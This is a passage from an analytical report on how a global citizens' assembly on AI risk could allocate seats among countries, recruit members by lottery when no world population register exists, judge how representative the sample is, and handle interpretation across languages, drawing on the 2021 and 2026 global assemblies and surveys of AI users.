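| Nigeria | 242 million | 2.9 (3) | 0.5 (0 or 1) | 1.9 (2) | 2.1 (2) | 3.9 (4) |
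| Germany | 84 million | 1.0 (1) | 0.5 (0 or 1) | 1.1 (1) | 0.9 (1) | 0.7 (1) |
| Tuvalu | 9,362 | 0.0001 (0) | 0.5 (0 or 1) | 0.01 (0) | 0.2 (0) | 0.0002 (0) |
| The 92 states with under 0.1% of humanity each | 240 million | 2.9 | 47.7 | 15.2 | 20.3 | 2.9 |

The method of largest remainders converts each country's share into a whole number of seats. Each country first gets the whole part of its share, and the remaining seats go, one each, to the countries with the largest fractions. Under the proportional rule, the whole parts fill 61 seats and the fractions decide the other 39. Peru, with a share of 0.42, gets the last seat, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with a share of 1.41, just misses a second. Peru's 35 million people and the Congo's 116 million therefore have one seat each. In all, 48 countries get at least one seat, and the other 145, with about 1.15 billion people, get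 none.

Rounding does even more damage to the rules meant to help small countries. The 92 smallest states are together entitled to 15 seats under the square-root rule and 20 under the floor and ceiling. The method of largest remainders gives them none, because no state's fraction of a seat is large enough to be rounded up. A floor of a fifth of a seat has no effect if it is always rounded down.

Organisers can avoid this by treating the fraction as the chance of a seat. They lay the 193 shares end to end along a line 100 units long, pick a random point in the first unit, and mark further points at one-unit intervals after it. Each point gives a seat to the country whose share it falls in, so the total is always 100. Germany, with a share of 0.85, has a member in 85% of assemblies. Tuvalu has one in a fifth of them, compared with about one in 8,800 under the proportional rule. Equal seats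 per state would also require a lottery, since 193 countries would have identical claims to 100 places.

The bottom row of the table is the best argument against equal seats per state. Ninety-two states that together have fewer people than Nigeria would hold nearly half the assembly, while Nigeria would have at most one member. Equal seats may suit a body whose members speak for governments, which all have the same legal standing, but they are hard to defend for a body meant to find out what people think.

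Any rule that allocates seats by state also has to define what counts as a state. Taiwan isn't a UN member, so the calculation excludes its 23 million people, though 133 member states have smaller populations. The calculation excludes about 45 million people in all, and an assembly that claims to represent everyone alive would have to add them.

### Penrose's argument and voting in blocs

Penrose had a mathematical reason for the square-root rule, although it looks like a diplomatic compromise between the first two rules. He imagined a two-stage vote in which the citizens of each country elect one delegate and the delegates then vote in an assembly. A citizen has power over the result only if their vote decides who the delegate is and the delegate's vote decides what the assembly does.

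Suppose a country has 2*j* + 1 voters and each votes yes or no as if tossing a coin. A voter decides the result only when the other 2*j* split evenly, which in a large country has a probability close to 1/√(π*j*). A voter in a country four times as large is therefore half as likely to be decisive. If every resident voted, a Tuvaluan would be decisive in about one vote in 121 and an Indian in about one in 48,000, so the Tuvaluan would be decisive about 397 times as often.

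To cancel this out, Penrose suggested that a delegate's power should rise with the square root of their country's population, as *From a toy model to the double square root voting system* explains. India's delegate would then have 397 times as much power as Tuvalu's, and the two citizens would again have equal influence.

A delegate's power depends on both its share of the votes and how many votes a proposal needs to pass. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) argues that the right threshold makes power almost exactly proportional to vote share, so that every citizen of every member state has the same influence. Experts have proposed thresholds ranging from 60% to 74%. The main practical proposal, the Jagiellonian Compromise, would have combined square-root weights with a formula for the threshold in the Council of the European Union, where ministers vote on behalf of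 their countries. Poland argued for square-root weights in 2007, but the Council didn't adopt them.

A citizens' assembly lacks the first of Penrose's two stages. Indians wouldn't elect the Indian members, so no Indian could cast the deciding vote for one. Ordinary people get power only by being drawn, and each member then has one vote. The proportional rule gives everyone the same chance of being drawn. The square-root rule gives India 4.6 seats for 1.48 billion people and Tuvalu 0.01 for 9,362, so a Tuvaluan is 397 times as likely to be drawn as an Indian. In Penrose's system, the same weights make citizens equal by offsetting a gap in voting power of exactly that size.

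The argument would regain some force if members from one country voted together. Suppose India has 18 members, a proposal needs 51 votes, and everyone else votes by coin toss. If the 18 always vote the same way, they decide the result about 95% of the time, compared with about 8% for a single member voting alone. A government that could instruct its citizens, or a national press that had already shaped their opinions, might lead the 18 to vote largely as a bloc, and giving India fewer seats would then be a reasonable precaution.

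Organisers can take simpler precautions against national bloc voting. They can mix nationalities at the discussion tables, hold a secret ballot and forbid national caucuses. They can also check afterwards whether members from the same country voted alike. If the 18 Indian members split 11 to seven, for example, the assembly needs no protection against an Indian bloc.

Penrose's rule is shaky even for delegates because it assumes that citizens decide independently and are evenly divided. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) reports that the rule "lacks robustness" when researchers change such assumptions. In a 2004 study of real elections, Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi found that large electorates split much less evenly than they would if voters tossed coins, so a single vote in a large country is decisive even less often than Penrose's rule assumes. Their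 evidence supported weights close to the 0.9 power of population instead of the 0.5 power. India would then have about 13 times Germany's weight, compared with 4.2 times under the square-root rule and 17.7 times under plain proportionality.

Other theorists instead choose weights that bring the delegates' decisions as close as possible to those of a direct referendum. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, for instance, measured how far the number of citizens who agree with an assembly's decision falls short of the size of the popular majority. An assembly chosen by lottery already pursues this goal, since a fair sample of the world's people should usually vote as the world would after hearing the same evidence. That is a good reason to start with seats in proportion to population and depart from this only for a stated purpose.

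### Countries too small to be drawn

So far the organisers have fixed each country's number of seats in advance. They could instead draw 100 people independently from the whole world, without country quotas. Everyone would have the same chance of being chosen, and the organisers would not have to decide whether to count Taiwan as a separate country.

But a country with 0.1% of humanity would usually have no member. The chance that any one draw does not pick someone from it is 0.999, so the chance that none of the 100 draws does is 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.905. A country of that size has 8.3 million people, slightly more than Laos and slightly fewer than Sierra Leone. Kenya, with 0.7% of humanity, would have no member in about 49% of assemblies, and Germany would have none in 36%. India would always have some members, but the number would range from about ten to about 25 in 19 assemblies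 out of 20.

This wrongs no individual, because a Laotian has exactly the same chance of being selected as an Indian. The 92 smallest states together would also average about three members, and only 5% of assemblies would have no member from any of them. But the assembly would lose knowledge of particular places. Three members from Laos, Denmark and Paraguay can't say what it would mean for a Pacific island to lose its one internet cable to an AI-run cyberattack. People in countries that never get a member may also see little reason to accept the results.

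Regional quotas are the mildest remedy. Organisers divide the world into regions, fix each region's seats by population, and draw members at random within each region. This removes most of the luck for large populations and would prevent an assembly with only ten Indians. It does much less for small populations. The 12 Pacific island states in the UN have 13.7 million people, which entitles them to a sixth of a seat. If the organisers round that up to one, the member will come from Papua New Guinea four times out of five, and from Tuvalu about once in 1,500 assemblies.

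Adding members lowers the chance that a small country has none, but slowly. In *How representative is it really?*, Redman gives the usual size of a mini-public as 30 to 100 people, while a critic corresponding with Redman puts the minimum for representativeness at 370, about the number a pollster would need for a margin of error of five percentage points. With 370 independent draws, a country with 0.1% of humanity would still have a 69% chance of having no member. With 1,000 the chance is 37%, and with about 3,000 it is 5%. Meta's poll in 32 countries had nearly 6,500 participants, so such numbers are possible online, but each member could get to know only a tiny fraction of the others.

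A larger assembly can guarantee every country a seat with only a modest loss of proportionality. With 1,000 seats, organisers could give every UN member state one and divide the other 807 by population. India would have 145 members, or 14.5% of the total instead of 17.9%, and Tuvalu would have one. Somebody would have to pay for 1,000 people to take part.

Reserving seats has the same effect in a small assembly, though less completely. If ten of the 100 seats went to the 92 smallest states, and a lottery picked which ten states filled them, each of the 92 would have a member in about one assembly out of nine. People in those 92 states would be on average 3.7 times as likely to be drawn as people elsewhere, and the other 101 states would give up about seven seats in total.

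The organisers could keep all ten members and still weight votes by population. Pollsters do something similar when they interview extra members of a small minority and then give each of their answers less weight. The ten members would participate fully in the discussion, but each of their votes would count as 0.29, giving them a combined 2.9 votes, in proportion to their populations. Each of the other 90 votes would count as 1.08. A proposal supported by all ten and 42 others would pass by 52 to 48 on an unweighted count but fail by about 48 to 52 on the weighted one.

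Reweighting votes would be awkward in practice. A woman from Tuvalu would spend four days arguing with a man from India as an equal and then learn that her vote was worth about a quarter of his. A secret ballot would need two kinds of ballot paper, or software that members trusted. For an assembly that only advises, it would be simpler to give each member one vote and publish the weighted result beside the unweighted one. The extra seats don't change the outcome when the two results agree, as they will whenever the majority is large. If the results differ, readers should treat the vote as a near tie.

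One Tuvaluan member should not be expected to represent Tuvalu, whichever remedy gave her the seat. If the aim is to hear about the dangers to small islands, a well-prepared witness would probably do that better. Regional quotas with a few reserved seats seem enough for an advisory body of 100.

### Reserving seats for the people most affected

A recent British study suggests that giving some groups extra seats need not make everyone else trust an assembly less. Anthony Kevins of Loughborough University and his team surveyed about 3,000 people across the United Kingdom on how much authority citizens' assemblies on climate change should have. Some read that a lottery would choose all the members. Others read that it would choose half, with the other seats reserved for the people most affected by climate change or climate policy, such as young people or energy workers.

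According to Loughborough University's *People are more likely to trust climate assemblies when those most affected*, respondents consistently saw assemblies that mixed random selection with reserved places as more legitimate than purely random ones. The researchers had expected the reserved places to seem less fair. The paper itself, *Is sortition the ideal?* (2026), draws on two survey experiments whose plans the team registered in advance, which makes a chance result less likely. It also reports more public support for assemblies with targeted recruitment.

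An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. In *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (2025), Germann asked 1,308 people in Ireland to judge an invented decision about a universal basic income of €200 a week. Parliament always decided against the respondent's view. In some versions it acted alone, and in others it first consulted a mini-public, which reached the same conclusion. When the mini-public closely matched the population, respondents rated the process as much fairer than when parliament had acted alone, by about 60% of a standard deviation. When university graduates' share of the places was five percentage points too high, the gain fell by roughly half. Distortions of 20 points could eliminate it.

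The two results are compatible if people care about why a group has extra places. Graduates in the Irish scenario were over-represented for no good reason, while energy workers in the British one were over-represented for a reason that respondents could understand. Organisers who give the smallest states ten seats would therefore do well to announce and explain this beforehand, because it might look like a fault in the sample if a journalist discovered it later.

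Neither study can show how people would react to a global body. Kevins's respondents and the groups with reserved seats all lived in the same country. Someone who agrees that a Scottish oil worker should have a larger say in British climate policy could still reject giving Nigerians a larger say than Britons in a decision that binds or advises both. The survey was also about climate change, where people have a fair idea of who gets hurt. The reserved half included both people who might lose from the policy and people who might lose from the warming, so respondents on either side could see some of the extra members as allies.

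The British design may be impossible to apply to the most serious AI risk, because an accident that could kill everyone leaves no group that is less affected and could be given fewer seats. The design is better suited to narrower questions. For example, an assembly on automating customer service could reserve half its seats for call-centre workers and customers who depend on the service, and most people would understand why.

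### Who would set the weights for AI

Stake weights extend the idea of reserved places to the whole assembly, so the organisers must give every country a weight. The age weight in the table is very sensitive to its cut-off. India's median age is 29.2, so its people count double when the cut-off is 30. Lowering the cut-off to 29 would reduce India's seats from 24 to 14. A sliding scale would avoid this sudden drop, but someone would still have to decide how much more a year of a young person's life should count.

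Other measures of what people stand to lose from AI would shift seats differently. Weighting seats by the weakness of a country's hospitals, which would matter if an engineered disease spread, would favour Nigeria over Germany, while weighting them by the share of office jobs that AI could do would probably do the reverse. Counting everyone outside the United States and China double, because they have no authority over the leading developers, would cut China from 17 seats to ten and the United States from four to two. But Chinese citizens can't vote out the government that oversees their developers either, so the measure would be unfair to them.

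Money is another possible measure, and some proposals to reform the UN have used it. The geographer Joseph Schwartzberg suggested weighting each country's vote by the average of its share of the world's population, its share of payments to the UN budget and its share of UN membership, which is the same for every state. By his figures the United States would have had 9.1% of the votes and India 6.0%, although India has about four times as many people. An AI version might count investment in data centres as a stake, which would give extra seats to the countries that are taking the risk.

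Nobody is well placed to choose among these measures. Developers and host governments have an interest in the result. UN member states would each argue for the measure that favoured them, and could bargain for years. Experts could estimate job losses or hospital capacity, but their expertise can't settle how to compare a lost job with a lost life. The assembly can't set the weights for its own seats because it has no members until somebody has set them, which is another case of the boundary problem.

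A first assembly, with seats allocated by population, could set the weights for later ones. It would choose the measure used for those weights before anyone knew which decisions the later assemblies would face, so its members would find it harder to favour their own countries. It could also set a maximum weight, such as counting nobody more than twice. Weights chosen this way would be worth the effort for harms that are uneven and measurable, such as job losses.

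Age weights probably aren't justified for the risk of extinction, where equal weights are better founded and reproduce the proportional column. Even someone who thinks the young have more to lose should hesitate to weight countries by age, because doing so gives a 70-year-old Nigerian a better chance of a seat than an 18-year-old German. If years of life matter, organisers can reserve more places for young people in every country without changing the division between countries.

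## Choosing members when no list of the world's people exists

After dividing the seats, organisers have to find people to fill them. In a single country they can often start from a list. The Swiss assembly's organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, and Yahaba used its register of residents. Nobody keeps such a list for the world. Many countries have no reliable population register, and electoral rolls leave out foreigners and anyone who never signed up.

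The organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change had no list of the world's people, so they selected places before selecting people. They held a location lottery, which picked random points on a population map, and then asked a community host near each point to look for candidates there.

### The 2021 method, step by step

1. On 24 June 2021 an algorithm picked 100 points, using a NASA database of population density. Crowded places were more likely to get a point than empty ones, and a cap kept the most populous countries from getting too many.
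2. The organisers looked for a host near each point through an open call, their professional contacts and cold calls. They wanted trusted local organisations, such as libraries, sports clubs and faith groups.
3. Each host looked for four to six candidates within 200 kilometres of the point. Global Assembly's *How we will select the participants* recommends stopping people in the street and knocking on doors, because these methods work in most places and don't favour people with a mobile phone or a formal address.
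4. The hosts found 675 candidates in all. In a second draw, software picked one person for each point so that the whole group resembled the world's population in gender, age, education and attitude to climate change, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*.

The points fell in 49 countries. China and India got 18 each and the United States got five, all close to their shares of the world's population. Japan and Mexico got none, although each had about 1.6% of the population and so only about a one in five chance of being missed in 100 independent draws. Kenya and Peru had no member either, while Singapore had one. The lottery also missed Haiti, the Bahamas, Puerto Rico and the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change.

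The members closely matched the world's population on the traits the organisers had chosen, according to figures from Curato and colleagues. The age figures cover people aged 15 and over.

| Trait | World | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 49.6% | 50% |
| Under 25 | 20.6% | 20% |
| 25 to 39 | 30.1% | 31% |
| 40 to 59 | 31.1% | 32% |
| 60 and over | 18.1% | 17% |
| Never went to school, or left before 12 | 32.5% | 32% |
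| Left school between 12 and 19 | 51.5% | 47% |
| Left education at 20 or later | 16.0% | 21% |
| Think climate change is a global crisis | 58.9% | 60% |
| Do not think so | 33.1% | 32% |
| Don't know | 8.0% | 8% |

The largest gap is in education, where the most educated group had five places too many. In Germann's Irish experiment, an excess of graduates that size roughly halved the gain in perceived fairness. But a random draw of 100 people would often be off by as much, and this group was far from an elite. Democracy International's *Global Assembly* reports that 70 of the 100 members earned ten dollars a day or less. According to Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly*, 98 of the 100 completed the 68 hours of meetings.

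### Recruiting through friends

The algorithm chose the points at random, but it did not determine whom the hosts approached. A circle with a 200-kilometre radius covers about 126,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Greece. A host in a regional capital could therefore follow the rule without visiting the village where the point landed.

The rules required at least two degrees of separation between host and member, so a host could recruit a friend of a friend but not a friend. But in interviews with Curato and colleagues, some members described their hosts as friends. Others knew their hosts from language courses or had worked with them in civil society organisations. Some hosts had invited relatives of people they knew.

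They often had good reasons. Covid-19 lockdowns ruled out knocking on doors in many places. Hosts under authoritarian governments found it difficult to invite strangers to a political event. Some hosts lived far from their point or in areas with armed conflict. A host in a Latin American city thought approaching people in the street was too dangerous: "Maybe in Europe you can do it, but here, no."

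The evaluators suggest that recruiting acquaintances may be unfair because it favours people who already have connections to charities and campaign groups. They also suggest that the standard may be unrealistic in close-knit communities, where a host may know almost everyone and an impersonal lottery is impossible. Both can be true of the same village, but the host's lack of alternatives doesn't make the sample any more representative.

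Statisticians can calculate how far a sample is likely to differ from a population only if they know each person's chance of selection. The organisers knew how likely a point was to land in a particular district, but nobody knew how likely a host was to approach a particular resident. That chance may have been close to zero for someone who had never met anybody from a local charity. Matching on age and schooling doesn't solve this, because a host's friends can be the right ages and still be more trusting, or more interested in public affairs, than their neighbours.

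It isn't clear how many of the 100 members already knew their hosts. The evaluators deliberately focused on members from disadvantaged backgrounds, so their interviews can't give a reliable count.

Future organisers could pay hosts to recruit candidates more carefully. A host could divide the area around the point into blocks, pick a few at random and invite someone from every tenth household in them. Where the streets are dangerous, calling random telephone numbers would be safer, though it would miss people without phones. Every host could at least write down how they met each candidate, so that evaluators could check whether hosts' acquaintances voted differently from strangers.

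The population map can introduce errors even before a host gets involved. If the map shows a village of 1,000 people as having 500, the village has half the chance it should have of getting a point. Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, found that even the most accurate of the maps they studied underestimated rural population by half. WorldPop disputes this in *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation*, arguing that the study misread unusual local data from areas around dams and reservoirs. WorldPop makes such maps, so it has a stake in the argument, but its objection to generalising from dam sites is reasonable. Until specialists settle the matter, organisers could run the lottery on two maps and see whether the share of rural points changes much.

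### Similar views from varied backgrounds

Curato and colleagues also compared what members said in their small groups with the positions that scholars have identified in the worldwide climate debate. Most statements fitted one of two mainstream positions, which hold that better technology or better regulation can solve the problem while economies keep growing. Some members made arguments about justice, for instance that rich countries owe more because they have polluted for longest. Hardly anyone talked about adapting to a hotter climate, and nobody argued for giving up economic growth or denied that the climate was changing.

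The missing views need different explanations. Few people anywhere campaign against economic growth. If 2% of the world's people hold a view, a fair sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including nobody who holds it, and if it includes one or two, they could easily keep quiet. So the absence of opposition to growth may reflect world opinion fairly accurately, even though that view is prominent among academics and activists.

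Doubts about climate change are harder to explain away, because the organisers tried to recruit people who had them. They asked each host to find four candidates who thought climate change was an emergency and two who did not, and 32 members had said it wasn't a global crisis. But many members told the evaluators that they had known too little to answer the recruitment question meaningfully. Someone who wants strong action can also dislike the word "crisis". The quota may therefore have selected people who were unsure rather than people who disagreed.

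The organisers' choices probably narrowed the discussion further. Their framing question, how humanity could address "the climate and ecological crisis in a fair and effective way", assumed the point that a third of the members had declined to accept. A committee of nine experts, which concentrated on what could happen within five years, chose the witnesses and shaped the information booklet. The positions missing from the members' discussions were largely missing from the committee's meetings too, and the evaluators conjecture that the committee's framing was part of the cause. Without a second assembly that heard different experts, nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from the briefing and how much from views the members already held.

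An assembly on frontier AI could easily repeat this. Its members might include a Nigerian trader, a Polish nurse and an Indonesian fisherman, but if every witness believes that developers will build superintelligence and that the only question is how fast, they will probably discuss speed.

### The 2026 assembly on food and climate

The second global assembly used the same method with several changes. In September 2025 an algorithm again used a NASA database, this time to pick 105 points. Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* says that everyone had a "near-equal chance" of selection, subject to caps for countries and UN regions, a preference for at least 60 countries, and a slightly higher allowance for the countries most vulnerable to climate change. Hosts then looked for five to ten candidates per point, and a second draw in January 2026 picked one candidate for each point.

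The members came from more than 60 countries, compared with 49 in 2021, and met online for 42 hours between January and March. *Global assemblies*, from the Global Citizens' Assembly, lists age, gender, geography, income, education and lived experience as the traits the lottery was designed to reflect. It does not list attitude to climate change, which caused a lot of trouble in 2021.

The organisers deliberately departed from equal chances of selection by setting a minimum number of countries and giving extra weight to vulnerable ones, and they announced both rules. These rules make an assembly on climate change less likely to miss every exposed island. Larger pools of candidates also gave the software more choice in the second draw. Neither change stops hosts from recruiting people they know, because a pool of ten acquaintances is no more random than a pool of five.

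The final selection came about four months after the location lottery, and organisers had to find and support a host for every member. Developers and governments that want an answer next month will look for a faster method.

### Online panels and interviews with users

The Collective Intelligence Project, the non-profit that worked with Anthropic on its 2023 experiment, runs a series of surveys about AI called Global Dialogues. Participants answer questions online, add their own views and vote on other people's. The ninth round, on AI and democracy, had 1,103 participants in 69 countries.

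The participants came from Prolific, a company that keeps a pool of people willing to take part in online studies. Prolific sets quotas by region, so if Southeast Asia has 8.5% of the world's people, it gets 8.5% of the places. The company also balances participants by sex and country, except in regions where they are scarce, which are filled first come, first served. Those regions' quotas could therefore fill up with people from whichever country has the most Prolific members online that day.

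The Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges that its participants need reliable internet access and are disproportionately young, urban and comfortable with digital technology. In the ninth round, 67% were under 35, compared with a little over a third of the world's adults. The project describes that round as a structured dialogue, not a nationally representative poll. It had been less careful in its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which says that the earlier rounds asked "a representative sample of the globe".

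Hadfield (2026) provides a way to test that description, the Global Representativeness Index. It is based on total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between each group's share of the sample, *s<sub>i</sub>*, and its share of the population, *q<sub>i</sub>*. Subtracting this from one gives a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 − ½ Σ|*s<sub>i</sub>* − *q<sub>i</sub>*|

Over seven rounds, Global Dialogues scored between 0.33 and 0.36 on fine demographic categories. A score of 0.35 means that organisers would have to replace 65% of the participants to match the population. Even an ideal sample of the same size couldn't score 1, because many categories are too small to account for a whole participant, but these scores are only about 43% of the possible maximum.

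On age alone, the same formula gives the 2021 assembly a score of 0.98, using the four age groups in the table above. The ninth round of Global Dialogues scores about 0.69 when divided into people under and over 35, even though using fewer groups tends to raise the score. The assembly did well partly because its organisers had matched members on age, so this rough comparison doesn't show how representative either project was on traits that neither controlled.

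Anthropic used an even quicker method to interview nearly 81,000 Claude users over one week. It invited everyone with an account and included anyone who accepted, so participants selected themselves twice, first by choosing to use Claude and then by agreeing to talk about it.

The regional figures in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* show how far a sample can differ from the world's population. North America, with less than 5% of the world's people, supplied about 23,000 respondents, or 29% of the total. South Asia supplied about 5,000, or 6%, although India alone has 18% of the world's people. Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa each supplied roughly 2,000, although sub-Saharan Africa has more than 25 times as many people.

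Anthropic acknowledges that its respondents had already found enough value in AI to keep using it, and that the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. The article originally said that 67% of people worldwide viewed AI positively. The day after publication, Anthropic changed this to 67% of interviewees, so the figure now describes the company's customers rather than all people.

These interviews are still useful for learning what people worry about and why, since respondents could raise concerns no survey designer had thought of. An assembly's organisers could use the transcripts to draw up a list of questions, but not to claim that the world had accepted a particular level of risk.

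### Sampling error and selection bias

A sample can give a wrong answer because of sampling error or selection bias. Sampling error comes from chance in who is picked, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Selection bias comes from a method that systematically favours some kinds of people, and recruiting more people by the same method does not reduce it.

For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives a certain answer, the usual 95% margin of error is

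1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin is widest when opinion is evenly divided (*p* = 0.5), at 9.8 percentage points for 100 people and 3.1 for 1,000. If 55 of 100 randomly chosen members vote for a pause in frontier training, the share of the world that would agree after the same discussion could plausibly be from 45% to 65%. If 550 of 1,000 do, it is probably between 52% and 58%, and a majority is very likely. This narrower margin is the best statistical reason to draw 1,000 points, as the organisers of the 2021 assembly hoped to do one day.

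Population size hardly affects a sample's accuracy, so a hundred people can represent the world's eight billion about as well as Kenya's 50 million. But results for small groups within the sample are much less accurate. With 18 Indian members, the margin of error for Indian opinion is 23 points, so reporters shouldn't write that "India" supported or opposed anything.

All these margins assume that everyone had an equal chance of selection. To see what happens otherwise, suppose one adult in five uses a chatbot, and that 40% of users and 60% of everyone else would support a one-year pause. Worldwide support would then be 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 60%, or 56%.

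- A random sample of 100 people from the whole population would usually find between 46% and 66% in favour, and would show a majority for the pause about 87% of the time.
- A random sample of 81,000 users would find 40% in favour, give or take 0.3 points. It would almost certainly report a majority against the pause.

The survey of 81,000 chatbot users is 16 points off, and it would still be 16 points off with a million users. A random sample of just ten people from the whole population also has a typical error of about 16 points, so in this example it would be as good a guide to world opinion. Ten people would be too few for almost any other purpose, but the comparison shows how little a large sample helps by itself.

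Weighting can correct some kinds of bias. The organisers of Global Dialogues could count each older participant more heavily until the age groups matched the world's adults. The 1,103 participants would then be about as informative as a random sample of 770, and the margin of error would widen only modestly, from 3.0 to 3.5 points. But the older people in an online panel are the ones who do online studies, so giving their answers more weight doesn't show what a 70-year-old without internet access thinks. And if a sample contains only users, weighting can't recover the views of non-users, because the sample includes none to weight.

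With about 100 members, the global assemblies have a large sampling error, and hosts who recruit friends add a bias of unknown size. But the assemblies' method reaches people who have never been online, and hosts can lend them a computer. For an assembly on AI, including these people matters more than adding thousands of respondents who all use the same product.

### Traits to match in an assembly on AI

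Organisers of mini-publics nearly always match members on demographic traits and sometimes on attitudes, according to DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly*. Gender, age, region, education and income are sensible choices for almost any subject. For AI, it would also be useful to match on whether people live in a town or a village, since this affects their internet access and the kinds of work available to them.

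Organisers should also match members on AI use, because it seems to be related to what people think about AI. The Collective Intelligence Project reports in its index that the more people use AI, the more they fear its effects on the economy. Matching on education or region may not capture such differences, since neither divided Americans heavily on most questions when Anthropic asked them about AI. The index doesn't show that using AI changes people's opinions, but organisers don't need to know the cause. If users and non-users think differently, an assembly with too many users will give a distorted answer.

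The host system makes this imbalance likely. The 2021 organisers included co-working spaces and innovation hubs among their examples of suitable hosts. That did little harm in an assembly on climate change, but an innovation hub manager who invites acquaintances to discuss AI will find people who use it every day.

Many people use AI without knowing it, for example when a phone translates a message, so a recruiter should ask about something concrete, such as whether the person has asked a chatbot a question in the past month. Three groups would probably be enough: people who never use chatbots, those who use them occasionally, and those who use them most days. The target for each group has to come from a recent survey that reached people offline, and such surveys are expensive.

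Whether to set a quota for attitude to AI is harder to decide. People who already worry about AI, or already love it, are more likely to accept an invitation to spend several weekends discussing it, and a quota stops them from being overrepresented. But the 2021 experience suggests that people give almost arbitrary answers about subjects they have barely considered. Asking "Is AI an existential threat?" would be like asking a farmer about the climate crisis. A better question is whether AI will do more good or more harm to people like them over the next ten years, with "I haven't thought about it" offered as one of the answers. People who choose that answer should have their proper share of the seats, which may be large.

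Attitude quotas apply only when members are selected, so members remain free to reconsider their views, which is what they are there to do. Organisers should publish members' initial answers beside their final votes, so that readers can see whether members changed their minds during the assembly or already agreed when they were recruited.

The assembly has only 100 seats, but two sexes, four age groups, three levels of education, three levels of AI use and three attitudes to AI make 216 combinations, even before counting regions. The software can match the total for each trait but not every combination, so an assembly could have the right number of old people and the right number of daily AI users without including any old people who use AI daily. Each added target also leaves less to chance, and with only six or seven candidates at each point, strict targets on many traits might leave the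 software very few possible assemblies to choose from. It would be better to set strict targets for four or five traits, allow a margin of several seats on attitude to AI, and ask hosts for larger pools.

Some theorists prefer to choose members for their viewpoints. *How to constitute global citizens' forums* (2024) compares random selection with selection for demographic diversity, for diversity of views and for how deeply a decision affects people, and proposes combining them in a global assembly on genome editing. Selecting for views would have made a real climate sceptic a member in 2021. But it also gives organisers a great deal of power, because they have to decide which views on AI deserve a seat. Inviting witnesses who disagree sharply is a safer way to get neglected arguments heard, because the members who vote are not chosen for their opinions.

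Selection should never require fluency in English, even though requiring it would make the meetings far easier to run. In 2021 some of the people hosts approached nearly refused because they didn't speak English, and agreed only after the hosts promised translators.

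## Deliberating across languages and translating ideas of AI risk

An interpreter lets members who speak no English follow a discussion and join in, but these members may still mean something different by "AI safety" from the others. Good interpreting can even hide the difference, because the conversation runs smoothly while people talk about different dangers. Organisers therefore have to provide interpreting during the meeting and check beforehand whether the key ideas mean the same thing in each language.

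The political theorist Alan Patten, whose view Verhasselt (2022) discusses, holds that deliberative democracy doesn't need a common language as long as interpreters or bilingual people can help participants understand each other. How well they do so depends heavily on the format.

### English with personal interpreters

According to Curato and colleagues, the members of the 2021 assembly spoke at least 13 languages, and 64% needed a translator. The organisers chose English as the "global exchange language". Hosts, facilitators and notetakers had to know it, and the expert evidence and session plans were in English. Members who didn't know English depended on their community host or on a translator the host supplied.

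This arrangement can include anyone for whom the organisers can find one bilingual helper, which is an advantage in a world with more than 7,000 languages. But the member then depends entirely on that helper. Some translators were good at putting English statements into a context the member would recognise, while others struggled with jargon. A South Asian member who understood Hindi heard a woman say one thing and the man translating for her say another. An observer noticed that members would talk for a long time, and the translator then had to sum it all up in one sentence and leave out the stories. Several members said they felt intimidated because they didn't speak English, and that English speakers seemed to dominate.

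Interpreting also takes up speaking time if the interpreter waits for the speaker to finish. Suppose six members share a two-hour session and four of them need an interpreter. If each member gets 20 minutes, the two English speakers can talk for all 20, but the others can talk for only ten. To let everyone talk for the same time, the facilitator would have to give the English speakers 12 minutes each and the others 24, which would cut the group's total talking time from 80 minutes to 72.

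English speakers had an advantage in preparation too. One task was to compare the results of the COP26 climate summit with the assembly's own declaration, using a spreadsheet with automated translations. An English-speaking member objected that people who could follow English-language news had an unfair head start. The facilitator gave the group more time and let members answer later on WhatsApp. An assembly on AI would face the same problem, since most leading developers outside China publish their safety documents in English.

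### Simultaneous interpretation

At the European Union's citizens' panels, members wear headphones and can choose among 24 languages. Interpreters translate while the speaker is still talking, which takes much less time than waiting for the speaker to pause. DemocracyNext's *Randomly selected people find common cause in 24 languages* (2026) describes a panel of 150 people who met over three weekends in 2025. To keep the interpreting manageable, the organisers divided members into groups of about a dozen, with three or four languages per group, and kept the groups the same throughout. Organisers of single-language assemblies usually reshuffle the groups so that members hear from more people.

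A panel costs the EU about €1.5 million. An official said that interpretation costs no more than other items such as travel and accommodation, so bringing people together may cost as much as translating for them. Meeting online is cheaper, but an Estonian interpreter said that citizens then needed a lot of prompting to speak and found it hard to amend a document with people they couldn't see. These problems are relevant to a world assembly because both global assemblies so far have met online.

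Fiket, Olsen and Trenz (2014), in *Confronting European Diversity*, studied an earlier test, Europolis, a deliberative poll that brought together 348 people from every EU country a week before the 2009 European elections. They talked in 25 small groups, each with two or three languages and simultaneous interpretation. Afterwards, only 12% said language had been a barrier to following the debate, and 88% agreed that participation in the small groups had been equal.

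Recordings of four groups discussing immigration give a more mixed picture. In two of them, speakers of the moderator's language dominated, even after the researchers adjusted for how many people spoke each language. In one group with an Italian moderator, Italians made 65% of the contributions in the first discussion and Spaniards 12%. In the last discussion, which had only 16 contributions, the Spaniards made none. In another group, the Bulgarians' share of contributions rose from a third to half. Four groups are too few to show what caused the differences. But people can evidently feel that a discussion was equal when the recordings show otherwise, so organisers should measure speaking time for each language as well as asking members whether they were satisfied.

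Interpreters rarely cover coffee breaks. At the EU panel, members first kept to their own language groups, and conversations between groups tended to be in English. DemocracyNext's *Do Multilingual Citizens’ Assemblies Work?* advises organisers to pay particular attention to these informal moments, which help members connect.

### Groups that share a language

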